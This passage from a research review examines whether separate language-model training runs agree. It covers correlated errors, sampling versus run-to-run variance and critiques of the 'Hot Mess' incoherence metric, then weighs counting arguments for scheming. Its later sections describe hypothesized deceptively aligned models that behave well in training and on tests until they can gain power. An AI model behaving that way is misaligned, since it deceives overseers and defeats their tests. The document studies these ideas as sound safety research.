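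A later study used almost the same collections of models and questions as Kim and colleagues. When the analysis did not account for question difficulty, the models' errors were strongly correlated, as before. When it did, most of the correlation on HELM disappeared, and the errors of some pairs of models became slightly negatively correlated. The correlation also shrank on the Hugging Face questions, but a clear pattern remained.

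This does not prove that the models are independent. The method estimates a question's difficulty from how often the models fail on it, so errors that all the models share look like difficulty. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 small models to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests (collections of decision trees). The forests seemed uncorrelated when the researchers analyzed them alone, but a correlation appeared as they added other kinds of model. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM seemed independent until the researchers added models from other companies.

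The problem is even clearer for models that differ only by seed, because they are independent draws from the same training procedure. A baseline that includes the exact rate at which runs fail each question leaves no excess agreement, even if 99% of the runs choose the same wrong option on every question. A researcher could then conclude that the runs make mistakes independently, even though they share almost all of them.

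Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing the baseline from theory and checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable ones. By that standard, the high raw agreement on both leaderboards is secure, and excess agreement is better supported on Hugging Face than on HELM. There, a statistical model with two kinds of ability separated the language models into two clusters that matched neither overall accuracy nor skill in particular subjects. The clusters seemed to follow the models' developers and families. This is evidence that related models share mistakes, but not that the whole field is converging.

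The experiments also do not test whether agreement rises with accuracy once the baseline accounts for question difficulty. Agreement could rise without any convergence between models, because accurate models make few errors on easy questions, and their remaining errors may be mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option.

The baseline also does not change how often two models fail together, which is what matters to anyone using one to check the other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. This method overrated models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. Goel and colleagues had models judge written answers without access to the solutions, and every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for accuracy.

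### Newer models and tempting options

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares 38 models, including some from 2026, on ten tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and general knowledge. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, the paper measures how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong.

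Some questions have a wrong option that many models choose, so the baseline for each pair is how often wrong answers from the other 36 models match on the same question. After this adjustment, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means the maximum. When pairs were grouped by how similar in meaning the models' writing was, both the most similar and the least similar groups averaged about 0.14. The models therefore shared modestly more mistakes than the baseline predicted.

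Some of the excess could still come from question difficulty. The baseline estimates how often both models should be wrong from their overall error rates, which treats every question as equally hard. Suppose two models are each wrong on the same half of a test because that half is hard. Of the questions that at least one model gets wrong, the baseline estimate is that both get a third wrong, but they actually get 100% wrong.

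Pairs also differed widely. On a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, four example pairs ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% on the unadjusted measure. To see what might explain such differences, Tieman and Markou measured how differently the models write by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. The more patterns two texts share, the more space compressing them together saves over compressing them separately. They corrected for patterns that come only from which characters the texts contain.

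Models whose writing differed more shared fewer mistakes on the separate tests. The rank correlation averaged −0.216 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten tests. The correlation is weak, but question difficulty is unlikely to explain it because the writing prompts were unrelated to the test questions. A shared origin, such as similar training data or one model learning from another's output, could affect both writing and mistakes. The study does not test the effect of model size.

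### Forecasts of real events

Models' errors correlate in forecasting as well as on exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the errors of the three pairs of models correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Spiro concludes that the models act almost as a single forecaster with some noise.

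These figures exaggerate how much the models have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models in a pair. Two forecasters who always say 50% have errors of −0.5 on every event that happens and +0.5 on every event that does not, so their errors correlate perfectly, even though they may have nothing in common except not knowing what will happen.

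Forecasters with some skill have the same problem. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters each give an average of 65% to events that happen and 35% to events that don't. Each also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 25 points, unrelated to the other's. The outcome contributes 0.35², or 0.1225, to the variance of each forecaster's error, and the random errors contribute 0.25², or 0.0625, for a total of 0.185. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.1225/0.185, or 0.66.

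These imaginary forecasters are about as accurate as the real models. Their average squared error (Brier score) is 0.185, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the three models. A correlation near 0.77 may still reflect some shared error, but much less than it seems to. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among members of human crowds, which is fair only if researchers calculated those figures in the same way for similar questions. Correlating the models' forecasts separately for events that did and did not happen would be a better test.

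Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data, since many of the events took place before training ended. Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly with near certainty, and the average correlation hardly changed. On the remaining 414 questions, GPT-4o and Gemini had Brier scores of 0.242 and 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

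The average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The shared outcome alone would not cause this, and the imaginary forecasters above did not show it. But three models of similar standing can't show whether the bias grows or shrinks with scale.

The job applicant ratings in Kim and colleagues' study have a similar weakness. The study asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, then subtracted scores given by people. These differences correlated at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models, but any oddity in a human score affects every model's difference, so some of the correlation may come from the human scores.

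### Stated preferences

Questions about what a model prefers have no official answer, so they are closer to the kind of question the counting argument concerns. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer. From these choices, they calculated each outcome's utility, a number that is higher the more a model favors the outcome. More capable models, as measured by MMLU accuracy, made more consistent choices and had more similar utilities.

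This suggests that stated preferences converge as models improve, but some of that convergence may come from models answering more consistently. Random choices make the estimated utilities less accurate, which makes models look less alike. If two models have the same underlying preferences but noise accounts for half the variation in each model's estimated utilities, those estimates will correlate at only 0.5. If noise accounts for 5%, they will correlate at 0.95. Correcting for this noise, as Chang and colleagues did for refusals, would help separate real convergence from the effect of more consistent answers.

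The baseline matters here too, because almost any model trained on human writing will prefer curing a disease to causing one, and a list with many such comparisons will make all models look alike. The method also makes a model choose even when it has no stable preference, and its answers to hypothetical questions may not match what it does when it can act.

### Why the mistakes coincide

Researchers have suggested several causes, which are not exclusive.

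**Shared web data.** Most developers train on large amounts of public text, so their models may learn the same misconceptions. Spiro found some support for this in the forecasting data. For questions settled before ChatGPT was released, human forecasters and the models tended to err most in one direction on the same topics (a correlation of 0.87). This fits the idea that the models learned human biases from text, but it rests on only five topics (p = 0.053), and the correlation was −0.28 for later questions. Chang and colleagues found that the mixture of pretraining data barely affected which jailbreaks worked. The important influences may have been common to all the mixtures, but shared post-training and question difficulty could also explain the result.

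**Training on other models' outputs.** Developers sometimes train a model on text that a stronger one generated. This would spread mistakes between companies, and it might explain unexpected matches such as the one between Google's and Writer's models. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers partly to avoid this effect, but a model in their comparison could still have been trained on another company's outputs. None of these studies measures how much of the agreement comes from such training.

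Developers may use similar preference examples in post-training. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose faster with accuracy among instruction-tuned models (those with post-training) than among base models. They also compared models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, including one that uses the Mamba architecture instead of the usual transformer. The table gives the CAPA for each pair.

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
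|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer (same developer) | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Instruction tuning raised similarity in every pair, by more than switching architectures changed it among the base models. But Goel and colleagues found base models well calibrated and tuned ones overconfident, so part of the rise in CAPA may reflect greater confidence rather than shared mistakes. Repeating the comparison with only each model's preferred answers would settle this.

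**Tempting wrong options.** A well-written exam question includes wrong answers that look right, so even unrelated models would often choose the same one. The results of Jo and colleagues suggest that tempting options and differences in difficulty could explain most of the apparent excess on HELM. Tempting options probably also explain part of the rise with accuracy, since better models no longer make the easily avoided mistakes that are spread across the options.

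Shared training data and tempting wrong answers overlap as explanations for why models make the same mistakes. A wrong answer may be tempting because it reflects a misconception that is common on the web, and a model trained on different text might not choose it. In that case, a baseline that adjusts for tempting answers also removes some of the effect of shared data. Separating the two effects would require models trained on text that differs much more than developers' usual collections do.

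Question difficulty and tempting wrong options probably cause most of the raw overlap in models' mistakes on exam questions, while shared origins add a smaller amount that varies greatly between pairs of models. The evidence is not good enough to show how much each kind of shared origin contributes, or whether any of them matters more as models grow.

### How unfamiliar are benchmark questions?

Most of these benchmarks are only mildly out-of-distribution, like the tests that Madaan and colleagues gave their ten models. They test knowledge that the training data cover, and some of the questions may be in the data. When models agree on a wrong answer, it is usually because they lack the same knowledge or share the same misconception, and less often because they learned the same rule when the training data fit two.

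Forecasts are less familiar to models if the event takes place after training ends, but Spiro's questions may not meet this condition. Stated preferences and ratings of job applicants have no single answer in the training data, though post-training may teach models what kind of answer people expect. The image networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested on silhouettes and altered textures are a clearer case of shared mistakes out of distribution. But all of those networks were trained on the same photographs, so their agreement does not show that developers using different data would get the same result.

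## Does a larger model answer more consistently from one sample to the next?

On multiple-choice tests, larger language models usually give the same answer more often when asked the same question repeatedly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that on hard questions, inconsistency accounts for a larger share of the error in larger models, but that share can rise even as a model becomes more consistent. The evidence is more mixed for agents that carry out longer tasks. All of these results concern repeated answers from one trained model, so they don't show whether separate training runs agree.

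### Variance within a model and between runs

Sampling variance is the variation among a model's answers to the same prompt when its weights stay the same. It arises because the program that runs the model usually picks each next token at random, according to the model's probabilities.

Developers control the randomness of sampling with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the sampling program uses the model's probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures favor the more likely tokens. A 60–40 split between two tokens becomes about 79–21 at temperature 0.3, and at temperature 0 the program always picks the more likely one. No sampling setting reduces run-to-run variance, which comes from differences in weights between training runs.

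*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the law of total variance to separate the effect of sampling from the effect of which questions a test contains. The same law can separate sampling from training. Suppose each run answers "yes" to some question with its own probability p, and the average of p over all runs is p̄. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) over runs + variance of p between runs.

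The left side is the total variance, the average on the right is the sampling variance, and the last term is the run-to-run variance. The table shows how the same total can divide between sampling variance and run-to-run variance.

| Chance of "yes" in half of the runs | Chance of "yes" in the other half | Sampling variance | Run-to-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
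| 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |

In every row, half of all answers are "yes". A researcher who took one answer from each run could not tell the rows apart.

Chang and colleagues took 20 answers per prompt, which let them separate sampling variance from variance between training runs. The standard deviation of their models' average non-refusal rates was 2.7 points between pretraining runs, 2.1 between post-training seeds and only 0.15 from sampling. The sampling figure is small because each average covers more than 64,000 answers. Even if every answer were a coin flip, the standard deviation from sampling would be only about 0.2 points, so the 0.15 figure doesn't show that the models treated a given prompt the same way each time.

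### The share of error that comes from variance

Hägele and colleagues did most of their work in a fellowship program run by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They asked whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. To measure this, they split a model's error on each question into two parts:

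error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average prediction, and variance is how far individual predictions stray from that average. Statisticians normally estimate both by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead sampled one fixed model many times, so their "variance" is not run-to-run variance. On the two main multiple-choice tests, they took at least 30 samples per question and changed the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from the prompt.

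Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. A score of 0 means a model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from inconsistency.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on several kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU
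- SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes problems in real software and unit tests check the result
- questions about safety, such as how the model feels about being disconnected

The most robust finding in the Anthropic hot mess paper was that error-incoherence rises as the model reasons longer or takes more actions. Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual had higher error-incoherence, though their accuracy was similar. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the answer options than a short one. If so, part of the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models.

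The results for size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared smaller Qwen3 models on each group. On easy questions, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) fell as models grew. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Both bias and variance shrank with size, but on hard questions variance shrank more slowly than bias, so it made up more of the remaining error. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise even on the hardest group.

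Two other results seemed to support the idea that inconsistency rises with size. In one, small transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. But these models always chose the most probable token, so the variance came from their different starting positions, not from sampling. The other was a survey in which five people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but these rankings are evidence about people's impressions.

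### Why a rare slip can count as pure variance

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) recalculated the results for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 from the original data and found that error-incoherence treats right and wrong answers very differently.

Suppose a model answers a question nine times, choosing the correct option A eight times and the wrong option B once. The calculation treats each answer as a 100% prediction for the chosen letter and 0% for the others. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct option. This would be infinite for a wrong answer, so the calculation adds 10⁻¹² to each probability. A wrong answer then has an error of −log(10⁻¹²), or 27.6, and a correct answer has an error of almost zero.

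1. The average error is 27.6/9, or 3.07.
2. The average prediction is a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 100%. Before rescaling, A gets e^(−27.6 × 1/9), or about 0.046, and B gets e^(−27.6 × 8/9), or about 0.00000000002. After rescaling, A gets practically 100%.
3. The average prediction is therefore correct, and the bias is practically zero.
4. The whole error of 3.07 counts as variance, so error-incoherence is 1, the maximum.

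If the model instead chooses B eight times and A once, the error is 24.6, of which 21.5 is bias and 3.07 is variance. Error-incoherence is only 0.125, although the model departs from its usual answer as often as before.

In general, if g is the share of samples with the correct answer and m is the share with the most common answer, a question's error-incoherence is approximately

(1 − m) / (1 − g).

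Whenever the most common answer is correct, m equals g and the ratio is 1, no matter how rarely the model is wrong. Graham and colleagues scored several invented sets of answers with the original code.

| Nine answers to a question whose correct option is A | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| A eight times, B once | 1.000 |
| B eight times, A once | 0.125 |
| A four times, B three times, C twice | 0.997 |
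| Each option three times | 0.940 |

A model that answers correctly eight times in nine gets a higher score than one that guesses at random.

The same thing happens over a whole test, where error-incoherence is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number of wrong samples. Suppose a small and a large model each answer 100 questions ten times.

| | Small model | Large model |
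|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 40 | 10 |
| Questions usually answered correctly | 60 (8 times in 10) | 90 (9 times in 10) |
| Wrong samples, out of 1,000 | 520 | 190 |
| Samples that depart from the usual answer | 120 | 90 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The large model is more accurate and more consistent, but its error-incoherence is twice as high because it makes fewer consistent mistakes. Graham and colleagues point out that this effect alone could produce the reported trend with model size.

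The measure is still valid for a narrower question, which is how much of a model's error is inconsistent. If a model usually answers correctly and occasionally slips, its errors are all inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues say they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur. But in the blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the word "incoherence" suggests something else. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would have very high error-incoherence while making hardly any errors.

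One of the paper's researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had studied. They later revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

### Do larger models repeat their answers more often?

Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the same answers:

- **Answer entropy** is zero if every sample gives the same answer and highest if the samples are spread evenly over the options.
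- **Self-disagreement** is how often two samples of the same question differ.
- **Flip rate** is how often a sample differs from the model's most common answer.
- **Lapse rate** is how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

On the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA, all four measures of variation were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families. Larger models therefore answered more consistently from one sample to the next, even on the questions where error-incoherence had seemed to rise.

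Some of larger models' greater consistency follows from their accuracy. The correct answer can't be more common than the most common answer, so a model's flip rate can't exceed its error rate. This limit falls as models make fewer errors, just as two runs can disagree less often when both are accurate. The comparison shows that larger models are more consistent, but not that they are more consistent than we would expect from their accuracy.

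In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend by asking models each question in a corrected version of MMLU ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. The table shows some of their results at temperature 0.7, as shares of all questions.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Consistent | Consistent and wrong |
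|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 base | 2 | 7% | 1% |
| Granite 3.1 base | 8 | 28% | 4% |
| Granite 3.1 instruct | 8 | 57% | 11% |
| Llama 3 instruct | 8 | 62% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 96% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 instruct | 72 | 91% | 12% |

IBM's two Granite base models give the closest comparison of size. But post-training also made a large difference. The tuned 8-billion-parameter Granite model was consistent twice as often as the base model of the same size. Greater consistency often meant repeating the same mistakes. Mixtral, a third large model, was consistent on 98% of the questions and consistently wrong on 29%.

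The trend is less clear for agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had agents based on 15 models attempt the same tasks several times, and found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They score the consistency of an agent's results on a task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

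This score equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so it falls and then rises as p grows, for the same reason that run-to-run variance can rise and then fall when each run either learns a skill or doesn't. An agent that fails a hard task every time gets a perfect consistency score, while a better agent that sometimes succeeds gets a lower one. That may explain part of the result, although Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.

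*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) likewise shows that a model can be consistently wrong. On hard questions, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, 52 of which were scored as wrong. The high share of wrong answers is partly due to the definition of a hard question, which was one on which models averaged below 40%.

A model's answers can also vary because a question is unclear or because the model has no preference between the options. To reduce both effects, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They sampled each model 20 times per question, and another language model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. An even split between two positions counts as two positions, and a 19-to-1 split counts as about 1.2.

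Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only 1.06 positions per question. A copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, as in the studies of emergent misalignment, averaged about 2.4. When asked who it was, this copy gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one. Fine-tuning can therefore greatly reduce consistency without changing a model's size. Other copies, fine-tuned on politically slanted economics answers, became as consistent as the original when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary data.

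### What this says about separate training runs

Neither Hägele and colleagues nor Graham and colleagues compared repeated training runs of the same model. Their results concern sampling variance, which can fall while run-to-run variance rises. Suppose the training data leave a question open, and half of all small models answer "yes" 60% of the time while the other half do so 40% of the time. If larger models lean the same ways but more strongly, the two halves might answer "yes" 99% and 1% of the time. Sampling variance would then fall from 0.24 to 0.01, and run-to-run variance would rise from 0.01 to 0.24.

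Training runs can also disagree even when each one answers consistently. In Qin and colleagues' study, small transformers settled on opposite rules for forming questions. Conversely, two language models trained from different seeds may assign almost the same probabilities to the next word, as Fehlauer and colleagues found for common tokens, yet write different sentences because the program samples from those probabilities.

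When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging brings a result closer to the model's own typical prediction, but not to that of a model from another run.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers on *The Hot Mess of AI*, argues that high error-incoherence would still be reassuring, because a model that pursued an unintended goal would not do so consistently across instances. Those instances are copies of a single trained model, so the argument doesn't depend on whether separate training runs agree. RobertM objects that the paper nearly assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein replies that scheming would appear as bias, since a schemer consistently achieves an outcome its developers don't want.

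That is true only where the schemer acts on its goal and somebody measures the result. Hägele and colleagues could calculate bias only on tasks with a known target, such as exam questions and unit tests. A schemer would try to do well on those tasks, so its bias and variance there could match an honest model's.

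## If runs agree, does the counting argument lose its premise?

Close agreement between runs would undercut one assumption of the counting argument, that SGD doesn't strongly favor some models that do well in training over others. The underdetermination premise would still hold, because a training procedure can produce the same kind of model every time even when the data permit several kinds. Agreement also doesn't show whether the runs share the behavior developers wanted. And because schemers would behave well on almost any test, runs could match on every test so far and still produce models with different goals.

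### A parallel argument with a false conclusion

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the step from "there are more schemers" to "SGD probably selects a schemer". They use the same steps to argue that neural networks overfit, meaning that they fit their training examples but fail on new ones:

1. A network that generalizes has to implement a fairly specific function.
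2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.
3. So there are "more" networks that overfit.
4. So, other things equal, SGD will probably produce a network that overfits.

One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions that assign a sum to every pair. That number has about 430 million digits. Counting only the functions that get the 992 training problems right shortens it by only about 4,300 digits. Nearly all the remaining functions are wrong on most new problems, but trained networks do learn to add.

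SGD also passes near many bad solutions before ending at a good one. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks with an extra reward for doing badly on held-out examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50% and an ordinary network scored 98.5%. Their weights were usually close to those that ordinary training finds.

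This is strong evidence against treating SGD as a random draw from all the functions that fit the data, as the strict counting argument seems to do. Belrose and Pope apply the same objection to the hazy version, because there seem to be "lots of ways" to overfit too. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25%.

Carlsmith replied that someone who knew nothing about SGD should have taken overfitting seriously. On this view, the reasoning was sound even though experiments later overturned its conclusion. He allowed that the same experiments might show something about SGD's other preferences, just as seeing Bob seek out Mexican food in another city would give us a reason to expect him at a Mexican restaurant here.

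A schemer also differs from an overfitted network in how it performs on new examples. Steven Byrnes pointed out in a comment on the essay that a capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its long-term goal. It would do the same on held-out examples. Good test scores therefore rule out overfitting, but they can't distinguish a schemer from a model with good goals.

Another commenter replied with the example of CoinRun, where moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to produce agents that looked for it, although countless odd rules would also have fit those levels. Byrnes agreed that counting arguments are weak for systems like these, which can't scheme. The disagreement is about whether the pattern continues in systems that can scheme.

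### What should one count?

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favor any of them. Coins and dice fit the principle because people design them to. A tumbling die can in principle come to rest at any angle, but it almost never stops on a corner. The probabilities also depend on how one divides up the outcomes, so if the only options are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50% chance.

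*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means.

| How to choose the chord | Chance that it is longer than the triangle's side |
|---|---|
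| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method treats a different set of things as equally likely, and this also happens with goals. If an AI's possible motives are wanting what the developers want, wanting reward, and scheming, and each is equally likely, the probability of scheming is one third. If scheming is instead split into 999 separate goals, such as making paperclips or staples, and each counts as its own motive, the probability is 999 out of 1,001, or 99.8%.

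Counting still has some value. A commenter on the 2026 post argued that nearly any reasonable list would give friendly goals a tiny share, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on which list one chooses. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but less the further the list is from how training works. Belrose has defended the essay's title by saying that a negligible amount of evidence can fairly be called none, so the two positions differ mainly in degree.

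Repeated training runs avoid the problem of choosing a list because they sample from what training produces. Defenders of the counting argument therefore need to explain what the runs should show.

### Counting settings of the weights

Many replies to Belrose and Pope accept that counting functions is a mistake. They propose instead counting the ways to implement each function, such as the settings of a network's weights that produce it. Simple functions can be implemented in far more ways than complicated ones.

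Computer programs make the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a program is a string of n bits (0s and 1s), and some rule needs only k of them. The other n − k bits can take any value without changing what the program does, so 2^(n−k) strings implement the rule. As a share of all 2^n strings, this is

2^(n−k) / 2^n = 2^(−k).

Each extra bit a rule needs halves its share. In the addition example, a program that memorizes the training answers must store 992 sums at about 14.3 bits each, roughly 14,200 bits in total. If a general procedure for adding takes 1,000 bits, its share is about 2^13,000 times that of the memorizing program. This way of counting predicts that networks generalize, so the overfitting parody does not apply to it.

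In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who defends a version of the counting argument, cites some evidence that networks resemble this picture. Mingard and colleagues compared the chance that SGD finds a particular model with the chance of getting the same model by drawing random starting weights until one set fits the data. The two chances were similar, though not identical.

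Weighting the options by simplicity changes the argument, and one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay asked what the counting still contributes. Your lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose, but this reasoning works only because every ticket has the same chance. Once some options are far more likely than others, their number matters less than their weights. Carlsmith also complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how SGD selects for it. He notes that by simplicity Hubinger means the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm.

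Hubinger compares three kinds of model, all of which understand exactly what the developers want and do it in training:

- an internally aligned model, which has the intended goal written into it
- a corrigibly aligned model, which wants to find out what the developers want and do that
- a deceptively aligned model, which is his term for a schemer

The schemer needs the least code, he argues, because any long-term goal will do. If writing down the intended goal takes 40 more bits than writing down some long-term goal, schemers have 2^40, or about a trillion, times the weight of aligned models. But if scheming also needs 50 extra bits of machinery, for instance to recognize when to stop behaving well, aligned models have 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of schemers.

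Hubinger assumes there is no such penalty. In his view, every capable model needs the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so only the goal differs. A schemer works out that it should behave well each time it runs, which takes computing time but no additional code. Belrose and Pope reject this view, arguing that training is unlikely to build a general planner with a separate slot for a goal, because a network that specializes in its task is more efficient. They also expect networks to favor functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that misbehavior would go unpunished.

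Nobody has measured these quantities in bits for a large network, so the sign of the difference is unknown. Agreement between runs can't settle the dispute, because two runs would both scheme or both not scheme about 99.8% of the time whether the ratio is 1,024 to 1 in favor of schemers or 1,024 to 1 in favor of aligned models.

### High and low path dependence

Hubinger's talk explicitly links run-to-run variance to path dependence. Under high path dependence, separate runs can end in very different models, depending on what each happened to learn during training, whereas under low path dependence, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution. He cites the 100 BERT models as evidence for high path dependence and grokking as evidence for low path dependence. In grokking, a small network does badly on new arithmetic problems for a long time and then learns the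 exact rule. He leans slightly toward low path dependence but considers both plausible.

He expects scheming either way, on the assumption that training is varied enough for the model to need a full understanding of what the developers want. Under high path dependence, the story runs as follows:

1. Early in training, the model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going to the right in CoinRun.
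2. It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. At that point it understands what training rewards better than its substitute goals reflect.
3. SGD can improve performance by making the model act on that understanding. Perfecting the substitute goals would take many small steps with diminishing returns, and so would teaching the model to defer to the right source of instructions.
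4. A shorter route is to extend a substitute goal over the long term, so that the model wants gold coins forever and not just in this episode. The model can then work out for itself that it should do whatever training rewards, and its performance jumps.
5. From then on, performance no longer depends on which goal the model has, so training has almost no reason to change it.

If this account is right, separate runs could end up with different goals because of accidents early in training, but the models would still behave the same way in training. A test that the models recognized as a test would not reveal the differences in their goals.

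Under low path dependence, every run finds whatever solution best fits SGD's inductive biases. Hubinger considers two of these biases. A bias toward simplicity favors schemers, and does so more strongly as the intended goal gets more complicated, because the schemer's own goal can stay simple. A bias toward speed favors honest models, because a schemer spends extra steps working out how to behave. He doubts that the speed bias will outweigh the simplicity bias. In a machine translation experiment, models just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new sentences, and he concludes that developers who want good performance will move away from a bias toward speed.

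In the debate over Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger suggested that larger networks are more biased toward simplicity because they can search among more solutions, including slow ones. Anyone who accepts this should expect runs to become more alike as models grow. That agreement would not reassure them, though it would reassure someone who thinks the simplest solution is the intended one.

The experiments so far don't put neural networks firmly in either category. The 100 BERT models, for example, differed on some kinds of sentence and all failed on another. Path dependence seems to vary with the task and the data, so a model could be consistent across seeds in its ordinary answers and inconsistent in its goals, or the reverse.

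### What agreement can show

The case against the premise starts from the strict counting argument. If training really left a wide-open choice, chance should make different choices in different runs. Suppose there are several possible ways of generalizing, and a run ends up with way i with probability pᵢ. Two independent runs match if both take the first way, or both take the next, and so on, so

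chance that two runs match = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If there are 100 equally likely ways to generalize, the chance that two independent runs match is 100 × 0.01², or 1%. With three equally likely ways, it is 33%. So if runs match 80% or 90% of the time on inputs that the training data leave open, something in the procedure strongly favors a few options, rather than leaving many equally likely. Agreement between seeds directly supports this part of Belrose and Pope's case.

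But the formula doesn't depend on which option gets which probability. The table shows three invented training procedures and the share of their runs that generalize in each of three ways.

| | Procedure A | Procedure B | Procedure C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what the developers intended | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Follows a shortcut | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Behaves well until it has a chance to gain power | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
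| Chance that two runs match | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.815 |

In every column, the last row is 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815, so a researcher who knew only that runs match 81.5% of the time could not tell the best procedure from the worst.

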